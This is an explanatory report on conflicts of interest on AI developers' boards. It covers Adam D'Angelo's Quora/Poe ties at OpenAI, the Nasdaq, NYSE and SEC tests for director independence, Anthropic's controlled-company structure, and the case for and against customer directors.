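# Conflicts of interest on AI company boards: customer directors, disclosure and recusal

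## What a board conflict of interest is, and how the question arose at OpenAI

A company director has a conflict of interest when an outside interest or duty could sway a decision they make for the company. A director can have a conflict and still vote as someone with no stake in the matter would. Such conflicts arise in every industry, because most of the people companies want as directors run, own or advise other companies. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, face them more often than most companies. They sell to banks, drug makers and software firms, rent computing capacity from companies that build rival models, and take investment from some of the same companies, so it is hard to find an experienced executive with no business link to their customers, suppliers or investors.

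The question came to public attention because of Adam D'Angelo, who sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while running a company that bought OpenAI's technology and sold its own chatbot product. In November 2023 he took part in firing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he kept his board seat when Altman returned.

### What directors decide and what they owe

A board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and the largest contracts, and decides whether to raise money or sell the company. It also oversees risk, which at an AI developer can include deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Directors do not run the business from day to day, but their influence starts well before any vote, when they read board papers and hear discussions. Through these, a director who also runs a software company may learn about a price change or a new product months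 before the market does.

American company law places two main duties on directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to pay attention to how the company is doing. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company, or a charity's mission, before their own interests. They may not use the organization's confidential information for another business or take an opportunity that belongs to it. Under the business judgment rule, courts normally do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake, even if the decision turned out badly. Directors who do have a personal stake can lose that protection.

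Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, and the measure of their success is the long-run value of the shares. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists three things the company must balance: the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

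Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives PBC directors wide discretion in striking that balance. Under section 365 of the state's corporation law, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The requirement that directors be disinterested is therefore an important safeguard, but it is harder to enforce than in an ordinary company. A contract that favours a director's own firm shows up as a loss if money is the only measure, but with three measures the director can defend a low price as good for the public, perhaps sincerely.

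A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to the charitable mission, and the state attorney general is the main outside enforcer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. So in 2023 D'Angelo was a director of a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity". His duty to that mission went beyond ensuring that OpenAI got a fair price from his company.

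### Customers, competitors, suppliers and investors

An outside business with ties to a director can be an AI developer's customer, competitor, supplier or investor, and each relationship gives the director a different reason to be biased. A customer wants low prices, early access to new models and usage rules that suit its own product. A competitor gains from knowing the developer's plans and from any delay to them. Suppliers of chips, data or computing capacity profit when the developer signs large, long contracts. Investors want their shares to rise and care about when they can sell, so they may push for faster growth or an earlier stock market listing than would best serve the developer's mission.

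These categories often overlap. Microsoft is the clearest example, because it had all four ties to OpenAI. It was a customer that licensed OpenAI's technology and an investor that held 49 percent of the for-profit arm, as Crouse (2023) noted in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*. It also supplied the cloud computing on which OpenAI trained its models, and it sold AI assistants that competed with ChatGPT. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with a holding of roughly 27 percent but did not change its other three ties.

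Anthropic has a comparable entanglement with a supplier. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) identifies one of its computing suppliers as the xAI division of SpaceX, which builds competing models. Either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and PitchBook puts the cost of an emergency move elsewhere at $3 billion to $5 billion. A director with an interest in that supplier would find it hard to read board papers solely as a director of Anthropic.

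Anthropic has addressed part of the conflict created by investor ties by limiting the voting rights of some shares. Its filing describes Class N stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires one, and whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". This restriction doesn't address conflicts of interest among people already on the board.

### Adam D'Angelo, Quora and Poe

D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website, and a former chief technology officer of Facebook. He joined OpenAI's board on 24 April 2018, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay John Loeber compiled from archived web pages and the nonprofit's tax filings. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time and did not open paid access to its models until 2020, so Quora could not yet have been a paying customer. The conflict arose while D'Angelo was already a director,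 and a check at his appointment would not have found it.

Quora later became a customer of OpenAI through Poe, its chatbot platform, which gives users one place to talk to models from several developers. Quora pays those developers for the use of their models. Poe opened to the public in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. From then on, people who wanted OpenAI's models could get them from OpenAI or from Quora, so each Poe user brought OpenAI revenue but could also be seen as a subscriber it had failed to win. Loeber describes Poe as partly relying on OpenAI and partly competing with it.

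The overlap widened that year. On 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference, OpenAI announced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share, and said a store for them would follow. GPTs competed directly with a feature of Quora's Poe, which already let users build their own bots on top of existing models. Any earlier board discussion of the plan would have been useful to D'Angelo as Quora's chief executive, but there is no public record of whether he attended one.

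Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, chaired the board until November 2023. WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reported that he later testified in court that he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least a partial recusal, after Quora launched its chatbot. (Recusal is a director's withdrawal from the discussion, papers and vote on a matter in which they have a conflict.) Brockman's account deserves some skepticism because D'Angelo was among the directors who removed him as chair. But Brockman was on the board at the time, and his testimony suggests that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how to handle the conflict months before anyone outside took an interest.

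The day after the firing, Loeber argued that D'Angelo should have resigned when he started work on Poe. He compared him with Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder and investor, who had left the board in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Hoffman left even though his conflict was less direct than D'Angelo's. The comparison is fair, though the stated reasons for leaving a board deserve some suspicion. A reader's comment beneath Loeber's essay cites reporting that Altman forced Hoffman out. When Elon Musk left in 2018, OpenAI also spoke of avoiding conflicts, while journalists described his failed attempt to take control.

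Hoffman's departure and two others in 2023 had shrunk the board from nine members to six. On 17 November four of the six, D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. A majority required four votes, so they could not have done this without D'Angelo's. He also seems to have asked for the memo in which Sutskever set out the case against Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that the independent directors had requested it and, when pressed on which of them, answered "most likely Adam D'Angelo".

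No public evidence so far shows that Poe had anything to do with the decision, and Loeber said he was not accusing anyone of acting on a conflict. But the directors refused to give specific reasons for the firing, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, so people looked at who stood to gain. A public recusal policy, or a record of when D'Angelo had recused himself under it, would have given them better information.

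Altman was back within days. The agreement for his return created an "initial" board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, noted that D'Angelo was the only incumbent. The board advisers she interviewed complained that the new board was too small and lacked diversity and expertise in AI. They did not object to D'Angelo's connection to Quora, but the board's small size also matters for conflicts of interest, because when one of three directors must recuse himself, only two are left to decide.

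The choice of directors to oversee the review of Altman's firing was an early sign of how OpenAI would handle this. Altman wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, his and Taylor's messages to staff of 29 November, that all three directors would oversee the independent review. Taylor's update of 8 December described a review committee of himself and Summers. It did not include D'Angelo, whose own conduct the lawyers would be examining, and Taylor did not explain why.

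### Altman's statement of 30 November 2023

Altman addressed the Quora question in a short post on X on the evening of 29 November, San Francisco time. It remains the fullest public account of how OpenAI treated D'Angelo's position.

Altman (2023) wrote that D'Angelo had "always been very clear with me and the Board about the potential conflict" in running Quora and Poe. He said D'Angelo had done what he needed to do to manage it, including "recusing himself when appropriate" and offering to leave the board if the others ever thought that necessary. Altman justified keeping him by saying that Quora was "a large customer of OpenAI" and that the company had found it helpful to have customers represented on the board. This argument has some merit but is open to substantial objections.

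Altman expected more conflicts if OpenAI succeeded, because it would touch many parts of the economy and have complicated relationships with many other organisations. OpenAI planned to respond with "full disclosure" and let the board decide how to manage each conflict.

Altman's statement is limited as evidence. D'Angelo had helped to fire him twelve days earlier and was now one of three people who could do it again, so Altman had every reason to be gracious. His account is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's. Both could be true if D'Angelo stepped out of some discussions and Brockman wanted him out of more, but "when appropriate" is too vague for us to know.

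Altman did not say whether D'Angelo himself or the other directors judged what was appropriate. Recusal is clearly appropriate for a decision on Quora's own contract, but the answer is less clear for the general price list, the launch of GPTs, or the choice of a chief executive who would set the strategy for both. Altman also did not say whether recusal covered the board papers or only the vote. A director who read the product plan before abstaining would still know what was in it.

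No figure was given for "large", so Quora might have accounted for a noticeable share of OpenAI's revenue or a trivial one, and OpenAI's models might have been a minor cost to Quora or the main cost of running Poe. Even if the sum hardly mattered to OpenAI, it could have mattered a great deal to Quora, whose chief executive's judgment is in question.

Altman also answered only half of the charge. He named Poe, but his defence, that customers make useful directors, applies to Quora as a customer, not as a competitor. He did not say whether "full disclosure" meant telling only fellow directors, which is easy and keeps the matter private, or also telling regulators, shareholders or the public. He left decisions to "the Board" without saying whether the director with the conflict would take part in them. Nor did he describe any circumstances in which the board would have had to accept the offer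 to resign.

The post on X was the only explanation the public had, and it left nearly every practical term undefined. None of this makes the arrangement improper. Directors commonly settle such matters case by case, and a post isn't expected to be as precise as a policy.

### The two boards in late 2026

As Altman forecast, more conflicts have arisen. Since October 2025 OpenAI has had two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time; most directors serve on both boards. After the reorganisation, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. It described all of them except Altman as independent, including D'Angelo. In 2023 Taylor planned to "step away" once the transition was over (Taylor,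 2023), but in July 2026 he was chairing both boards and running Sierra, an AI company he co-founded.

That month the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, would join both boards. The Foundation did not say in the announcement whether either bank buys from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026) called the two banks "exactly the sort of customers OpenAI wants". In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government's AI standards centre, joined the Foundation's board. He attends the Group's board as an observer, without a vote. His conflict is that his OpenAI role could influence his government work. The Foundation said that in his government job he would recuse himself from everything concerning OpenAI and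 from all model evaluations.

Anthropic has one board with seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held them in October, before the planned share sale. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and the head of a global health charity, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

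The trustees' choices include Chris Liddell, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it stressed the promise of AI in medicine and, like OpenAI with its bankers, did not say whether his company was a customer. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data software company Confluent, resigned in May. loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest but offers no evidence.

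## Identifying and measuring a director's outside ties

The chief executives of Novartis, Nubank and BNY have each joined an AI developer's board, and each developer could check its billing records to see whether its director's company is a customer. In practice, the board secretary, who keeps the board's papers and records, first asks the director about outside ties, then checks the answers against the billing records and measures any ties found. American listed companies have three numerical tests for measuring these ties, two from stock exchanges and one from the markets regulator. All three are based on payments and shareholdings, but a customer's stake in an AI developer's decisions can far exceed what it pays.

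### Questionnaires and the register of interests

A company sends a director's questionnaire to each candidate before appointment and to each sitting director once a year. Lawyers write the questions to cover everything the rules will require the company to decide or disclose. Directors list their jobs, directorships and larger shareholdings, their close relatives' employers, and any deal with the company in which they or a relative have an interest. An AI developer has good reason to also ask which models the director's own company uses, whether it is building an AI product, and what the director holds through funds.

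A director's answers about outside ties are limited by what the director knows. The head of a large bank, for example, may not know which department pays for which model. A question about "material" interests also leaves the director, whose judgment is in doubt, to decide what is material. It is safer to ask for names, sums and percentages and let the company secretary and the lawyers decide.

Fund holdings are easy to miss. A director who invests in a venture capital fund as a limited partner, with no say in running it, may not know what the fund owns, and its managers may not be free to tell. A questionnaire that covers only the legal minimum won't help, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on reporting public companies' deals with insiders, Item 404, has an exemption for limited partners. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*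 generally exempts an interest that comes only from being a limited partner, if the company's insiders and their families together hold less than 10 percent of the partnership. An exempt interest can still be large. For example, 2 percent of a fund that owns $5 billion of a rival developer's shares is worth $100 million.

Relatives' stakes cause similar trouble, because directors often don't know what their siblings or in-laws own. The rules also differ on who counts as family. Item 404 covers spouses, children, parents, siblings, in-laws, stepchildren and stepparents, and anyone who shares the household apart from tenants and employees. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) listing manual counts stepchildren and stepparents only if they live with the director. Neither covers a cousin or partner who lives elsewhere. A relative's ordinary job can be enough to require disclosure. Under an SEC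 staff interpretation reproduced in PwC's *Section 230. Item 404*, a company must disclose the pay of a director's child who works there and earns more than $120,000 a year, as many engineers at frontier developers do.

The secretary enters the answers in a register of interests, which lists each director's outside roles and holdings with their start and end dates. The dates let someone check later what the board knew when it made a decision. Besides a title such as "Chief executive, Quora", a useful entry records what the outside company buys or sells, the yearly sum, any product that competes with the developer's, and the board subjects the tie bears on. D'Angelo's entry would have needed updating when Quora opened Poe, and a register goes out of date if a director forgets to report such a change.

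### Checking the answers

The secretary then compares the register with lists the company already has: customers from the billing system, suppliers from the payments ledger, its own shareholders, and any start-ups in which it has invested. This finds ties that the director forgot or never knew about. But the names rarely match exactly. A customer may buy through a subsidiary with a different name, so the secretary needs the names of all the companies in the group, and the NYSE's rules count parents and subsidiaries in any case. Some customers reach a developer's models through a cloud computing company. The developer may bill the cloud company instead, so the customer may not be on its list.

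Competitors are harder to find because a competitor may not pay the developer anything. Someone who knows both businesses has to compare them product by product.

A yearly check is too infrequent for a company that keeps entering new markets. If a developer launches a coding tool, a director who runs a software company can become a competitor without having done anything. The secretary should therefore repeat the check whenever management plans to bring a new product, an acquisition or a large contract to the board, before sending out the papers.

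Competition is harder to identify when products are unannounced. The developer can't ask a director whether their company competes with a secret product without revealing the secret, and the director may owe their own company a duty to keep its plans quiet. A questionnaire in January 2023 that covered only products on sale would have missed both Poe and OpenAI's GPTs. Asking about fields of business, such as consumer chatbots or tools for building bots, avoids part of the problem. The two companies could also show their plans to an outside lawyer who tells them only whether the plans overlap, though that is expensive and both would have to trust the lawyer.

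### The Nasdaq and NYSE independence tests

Once the secretary has found a tie, the board has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. The NYSE and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Neither counts a director as independent if the director's outside business does too much trade with the company, though the two exchanges calculate the limit differently.

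Nasdaq's Rule 5605 applies to a director who is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the other organisation, or has a family member who is. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Nasdaq director independence standards rule 5605* (2026), the limit on payments in either direction is 5 percent of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more, in the current fiscal year or any of the past three. When a customer pays the developer, the percentage is therefore based on the developer's revenue. Payments that arise solely from investing in the company's securities don't count, so an investment firm's stake in a developer, even one worth billions, would not by itself cause the firm's partner on the board to fail this test.

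The NYSE measures payments against the other company's revenue, whichever way the money flows. A director fails the independence test if the company where they work has paid the listed company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2 percent of its own revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three fiscal years. The test covers any current employee of the other company, however junior, but not a controlling shareholder who has no job there. Relatives count only if they are executive officers of the other company.

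On either exchange, a board must do more than check that a director passes the percentage tests. It must also decide that no other relationship compromises the director's independence. The NYSE advises boards to consider whether a relationship is material to the director's outside organisation as well as to the director, which lets them consider factors the percentages leave out.

The tests take this form because the NYSE's concern, according to its commentary, is "independence from management", so it does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar by itself. The exchanges want directors who can stand up to a chief executive, and someone whose firm depends on contracts with the company may not do so. A customer director poses a different risk, since they might be willing to defy management and still push the company towards decisions that suit their own business.

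A director who fails the independence test can stay on the board, but they don't count towards the independent majority and generally can't sit on the committees that oversee the accounts, set executives' pay and choose new directors. Passing the test doesn't settle whether a director should vote on a particular contract, because Delaware law has a separate test of whether they are disinterested in that decision.

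### The SEC's $120,000 threshold

Item 404 requires public companies to disclose certain transactions but doesn't restrict who may sit on their boards. It applies when the company takes part in a transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their immediate families. A series of similar deals counts as one transaction, so a customer can't avoid the rule by buying in small monthly amounts.

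Materiality therefore matters more than the dollar figure, which almost any business contract exceeds. The rule has some fixed exclusions. A director has no reportable interest if their only link to the other company is a seat on its board, a shareholding below 10 percent, or both. The 10 percent includes the holdings of the reporting company's other related persons. Deals priced by competitive bidding are also exempt, as are certain banking services, such as holding deposits or acting as trustee for a bond issue. If OpenAI listed its shares and used BNY only for exempt banking services, Item 404 would not require it to report them, even with BNY's chief executive on its board.

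Cooley's *New SEC interps regarding Reg S-K, Item 404* describes an earlier SEC staff interpretation that let a company omit an ordinary business deal with a director's firm from its disclosures if the deal gave the director no special benefit and came to no more than 5 percent of either company's revenue. The interpretations that replaced it do not include this exception.

All these figures were current in early December 2026. The NYSE last amended its independence tests in 2013, and Securities Lawyer 101's summary of the Nasdaq rule dates from February 2026. The SEC raised the Item 404 figure from $60,000 to $120,000 in 2006. In 2008 the NYSE raised its separate limit on direct pay to directors to $120,000 too (Hamilton, 2008).

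The SEC figure is the most likely to change. Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested either raising it or relying more on a general test of materiality, according to two law firms' summaries of his remarks, Katten's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda describes various areas for disclosure reform in remarks* and a February note by Haynes Boone (2026). On 13 November the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed new rules on pay disclosure and listed Item 404 among the provisions to amend. These are only proposals, and the law firm alert *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 shareholder documents under the existing rules.

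### One customer, three tests

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue pays $100 million a year to an AI developer with $60 billion in revenue, and the customer's chief executive sits on the developer's board.

Nasdaq's limit is 5 percent of the recipient's revenue. The recipient here is the developer, with revenue of $60 billion, so the limit is $3 billion. The payment is $100 million, and the director passes easily. The NYSE's limit is 2 percent of the customer's $2 billion in revenue, or $40 million, so the director fails under that rule.

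The results differ because $100 million is about 0.17 percent of the developer's revenue and 5 percent of the customer's. Nasdaq's denominator, the recipient's revenue, makes sense for a supplier's chief executive because it measures how much the director's own company depends on the developer for income. For a customer's chief executive, it instead measures how much the developer needs the customer, although the concern is how much the customer has at stake with the developer, so the NYSE's figure is more informative here.

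The payment is more than 800 times the threshold, which triggers Item 404. The fixed exclusion for directors who hold only a board seat or a small shareholding does not apply to a chief executive. The company therefore has to consider whether the director's interest is material, and it would have trouble arguing otherwise when 5 percent of the customer's revenue goes to the developer. The old interpretation might have allowed the company not to disclose the payment, because $100 million is exactly 5 percent of the customer's $2 billion revenue.

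Changing the numbers or the direction of payment can change the results of the exchange tests, as the table shows. The developer's revenue is $60 billion throughout, and every payment is above the SEC's $120,000 disclosure threshold.

| Yearly payment | Nasdaq's line | NYSE's line | Outcome for the other company's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with $2 billion in revenue pays $100 million | $3 billion | $40 million | Passes Nasdaq, fails NYSE |
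| Developer pays $100 million to a supplier with $2 billion in revenue | $100 million | $40 million | Passes Nasdaq, but would fail with one dollar more; fails NYSE |
| Customer with $200 billion in revenue pays $3.5 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | Fails Nasdaq, passes NYSE |
| Start-up with $10 million in revenue pays $900,000 | $3 billion | $1 million | Passes both |

Nasdaq's threshold also rises with the developer's revenue. When the developer's revenue was $1 billion, the threshold was $50 million, and a customer paying $100 million would have been well over it. As revenue grows, that customer's chief executive could later qualify as independent even though nothing about the customer had changed. The three-year look-back delays this, because one year over the threshold counts until it drops out of the period. But if a developer's sales multiply every year, most of its customers'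 payments will soon fall below the threshold.

All three tests can miss a very large personal stake. Suppose the director is instead a non-executive member of the customer's board who owns 9 percent of its shares, and someone else controls the company. If the customer is worth $20 billion, the stake is worth $1.8 billion. Nasdaq's payment test does not apply because the director is neither an executive nor a controlling shareholder of the customer, and the NYSE's does not apply because the director is not an employee. The director also falls within Item 404's exclusion if no other related person's holding brings the total to 10 percent. The only remaining check is the board's general judgment about independence.

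### Dependence on access to the models

Even the NYSE's percentage is a poor measure of how much a customer depends on the developer. A bank that spends $100 million a year on AI assistants for its staff might be able to switch to another developer within months. The start-up in the table spends $900,000, but if its only product runs on one developer's model, a price rise or a change in the usage rules could put it out of business. The start-up's chief executive has a stronger reason than the bank's to sway the board, yet passes both tests.

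A customer's payments can also fall while its dependence on the developer stays the same or grows. If the developer halves its prices, the customer's bill may halve while its product relies on the model as much as before. Early access to a new model or a higher usage limit may be worth more to a customer than a discount, yet may not show up in the payments. Payments also can't measure a director's tie to a competitor that buys nothing from the developer.

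To measure dependence, a board would need different facts: the share of the customer's revenue that comes from products running on the developer's models, the time and cost of moving to another supplier, any special terms, and how much of the director's wealth is in the customer's shares. Analysts already make such estimates for supply contracts. PitchBook, for example, estimated the cost of an emergency move away from one of Anthropic's computing suppliers. No rule sets a threshold for these measures, so the directors would have to debate what counts as too much and record their reasons.

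OpenAI's shares are unlisted, so it doesn't have to follow any stock exchange's independence test, and its description of D'Angelo as independent doesn't necessarily mean he would pass one. Applying the NYSE's test to him would require knowing Quora's revenue and how much Quora pays OpenAI, and Altman gave neither figure.

### Anthropic as a controlled company

Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq, so Nasdaq's test will apply to its directors. But Anthropic describes itself on the cover of its share-sale filing as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which is a company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors.

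Just before the sale is complete, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders set up. The share will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of some directors, which is enough for the founders to win any general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will still elect the majority of the board through a separate class of stock.

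Nasdaq does not require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors, an independent committee to set executives' pay, or independent directors in charge of nominations, and the NYSE has similar exemptions. Anthropic could lawfully put one of its founders on the committee that decides the founders' pay, or appoint to that committee an executive of a supplier that earns a tenth of its revenue from Anthropic. The exemption matters less for customer directors. Few customers' payments come near 5 percent of a large developer's revenue, so most of their executives would pass Nasdaq's payment test anyway.

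The audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must still consist of independent directors, although SEC rules give a newly listed company up to a year to comply. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. Nasdaq still requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions. Item 404 and the directors' duties under Delaware law apply in full, and the company must tell investors which directors it considers independent and whether it is using the exemptions.

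A controlled company may choose to meet the ordinary standards anyway. If it stops being a controlled company, it has a year to appoint an independent majority. Anthropic is unlikely to lose controlled status by issuing more stock, because the Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the vote no matter how many other shares exist.

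## Deciding whether to give a customer a board seat

Even when a customer's chief executive passes the exchanges' independence tests, an AI developer's board still has to decide whether it wants a customer as a director. In 2023, Altman gave a reason to want one, saying OpenAI had found it helpful to have customers represented. OpenAI has since appointed to its board the heads of at least three companies that use its models, but it did not repeat his argument when it announced any of them.

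### Five directors and their companies

Robin Vince's bank, BNY, which looks after securities and cash for other institutions, was already an OpenAI customer when he joined the board in July 2026. American Banker's *BNY to give employees advanced version of OpenAI's ChatGPT* reported the contract in early 2025. BNY would use OpenAI's models in Eliza, its AI platform for all staff, and OpenAI would give the bank early access to new models. The agreement covers several years, but BNY declined to say how many or what it was worth. OpenAI (2025) later reported in a customer story that 20,000 BNY employees were building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

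OpenAI has published a similar story about David Vélez's company, Nubank. Nubank's customer service assistant runs on an OpenAI model and handles more than two million chats a month, and 5,000 employees use an internal search tool the two companies built together. Nubank also brings OpenAI new subscribers. When OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT plan in Brazil, Nubank (2025) offered its own customers free subscriptions of one month to a year. Nubank did not say which company pays for the free months. If Nubank pays, the money would count as a payment to OpenAI under the exchanges' independence tests.

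Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 while she was running Instacart, a grocery delivery company. A year earlier, when OpenAI let other companies start building on ChatGPT's technology, it had named Instacart among the first to do so, along with Shopify, where Simo was a director. OpenAI said it appointed her for her experience leading large organisations and dealing with complicated regulation.

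Simo left Instacart in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business. She has since left OpenAI, and Brockman took over her ChatGPT work, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Her move to OpenAI points to a risk unrelated to what Instacart paid, which is that a director who might want a job at the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive. Nothing public suggests that this affected her votes.

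Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose both Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Jay Kreps of Confluent as directors. It appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, which gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei pointed to the more than 35 new medicines he had helped bring through development and approval, and compared that work with getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale". Her argument doesn't depend on Novartis being a customer. When the Trust appointed Kreps in 2024, Anthropic stressed his experience of building up a technology company.

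| Director | Was the company a customer? | Main reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Vince, BNY | Yes, of OpenAI, with early access to new models | Leading a global institution through technological change |
| David Vélez, Nubank | Yes, of OpenAI, and it also distributes ChatGPT subscriptions | The same |
| Fidji Simo, Instacart | Yes, of OpenAI | Leading large organisations, regulation |
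| Vas Narasimhan, Novartis | Not established | Bringing new medicines safely through a regulated industry |
| Jay Kreps, Confluent | Not established | Building a technology company |

The closest OpenAI came to giving the customer relationship as a reason for the appointments was a remark by Bret Taylor in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. He said the two bankers' experience would be invaluable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". OpenAI may have chosen all three for other qualities, or it may have decided that the customer tie was easier to leave out than to defend. Either way, anyone checking whether BNY and Nubank are customers has to look in OpenAI's marketing.

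### What a customer can bring to the board

The best argument for a customer director is that customers know how the product fails. A developer can see that a bank's lawyer gave a model a contract and got a summary back, but usually not that the summary left out a termination clause and the lawyer noticed two days later. BNY's contract review assistant has cut the time for each review from four hours to one, across more than 3,000 agreements a year. The bank's lawyers know what they still have to correct in that hour, and OpenAI would benefit from knowing it too.

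A chief executive may not bring this knowledge into the boardroom. Vince is an unusually keen user. In Axios' *AI in the C-suite*, he rated his enthusiasm nine out of ten and said he starts the day with a plan that Eliza draws up from his calendar and email. But he also guessed that he gets only about 5 percent of the use he could from it. Eliza also selects which developer's model answers each question, so when it gives Vince bad advice, he may not know whether OpenAI's model is at fault.

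The staff who review BNY's uses of AI know them in more detail than Vince does, and OpenAI would probably learn more from a day with them than from a year of board meetings with him. BNY has a data use review board, which examines proposed uses of AI, and a release board, which reviews them again before they go live. The lawyers, engineers and security staff in these groups see failures that never reach the chief executive.

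A customer might also warn the board early that buyers are losing trust. Executives tend to present sales figures in the best light, and a large customer can keep paying under a long contract well after it has decided to leave. Someone who runs such a company and talks to others who do may hear about the problem a year before it shows up in revenue. Usage figures give some of the same warning, but they don't show why usage fell. If BNY's staff sent fewer questions to OpenAI's models, OpenAI would see the drop without knowing whether the cause was price, quality or a security worry.

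A customer director has reasons to keep quiet about problems with the product. A company that is planning to change suppliers doesn't want its current supplier to know, because it would lose bargaining power, and a director who is that company's chief executive owes it confidentiality. Chief executives who have publicly backed a product may also be slow to admit that it has disappointed them. A customer director is most likely to warn the board when their own company is happy with the product and other customers aren't.

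The third argument is that a customer can counterbalance investors and management. Investors gain from growth, and executives have plans and reputations to protect. Customers care more about whether the product works, whether it keeps their data safe and whether the developer will withdraw a model they have built on. They also have their own information about the company because they have seen its product in use. *Why You Should Invite a Customer to Serve on Your Board* (American Marketing Association, 2019) argues that most independent directors know little about the company and rely on its chief executive for information.

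D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman shows that a customer director can defy management, but management usually controls something the customer wants. OpenAI's executives will decide whether to renew BNY's contract, on what terms, and how early BNY gets access. A director in that position has less freedom to oppose them than one whose company buys nothing from OpenAI. A customer's interests also match the public's only sometimes. Both want secure systems, but a customer may also want looser usage rules and lower prices, which could leave less money for testing.

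### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the director's company gets better terms because of the board seat. This is less likely in BNY's case because the bank negotiated its early access more than a year before Vince joined the board. The board can also have directors without a stake approve the next contract. That would deal with pressure from Vince, but a sales manager who knows that the customer's chief executive helps oversee their boss may still offer an unrequested discount on the renewal. A standard price list would protect better against this, along with a rule that someone outside the sales team must approve any exception.

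Early access is harder to police than pricing because it doesn't appear on an invoice. A bank that gets a new model six weeks before its rivals, for example, could gain an advantage by using the time to rebuild its fraud checks. The developer has a legitimate reason to give some customers early access, since it needs testers. It could choose them by published criteria and record who received what and when, so that a reviewer can later check whether directors' companies got early access too often.

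A board seat can also let a customer see what its competitors are doing. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all give their employees access to large language models, as American Banker noted, and they compete with BNY in parts of its business. If one of them were developing a new product with OpenAI, the board papers might describe it. Directors must keep such information confidential, boards of large companies don't see most individual contracts, and the company secretary can withhold the few papers that name a rival. But because the rival bank can't check that these safeguards are followed, it may tell OpenAI less or take its most sensitive project to another developer, even if Vince never sees anything about it.

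Vince said he hoped his time on OpenAI's board would be "a good two-way street", referring to the experience he could offer a young company. There's nothing improper in a director learning from the job, but some of what Vince learns there belongs to OpenAI, and some may belong to its other customers.

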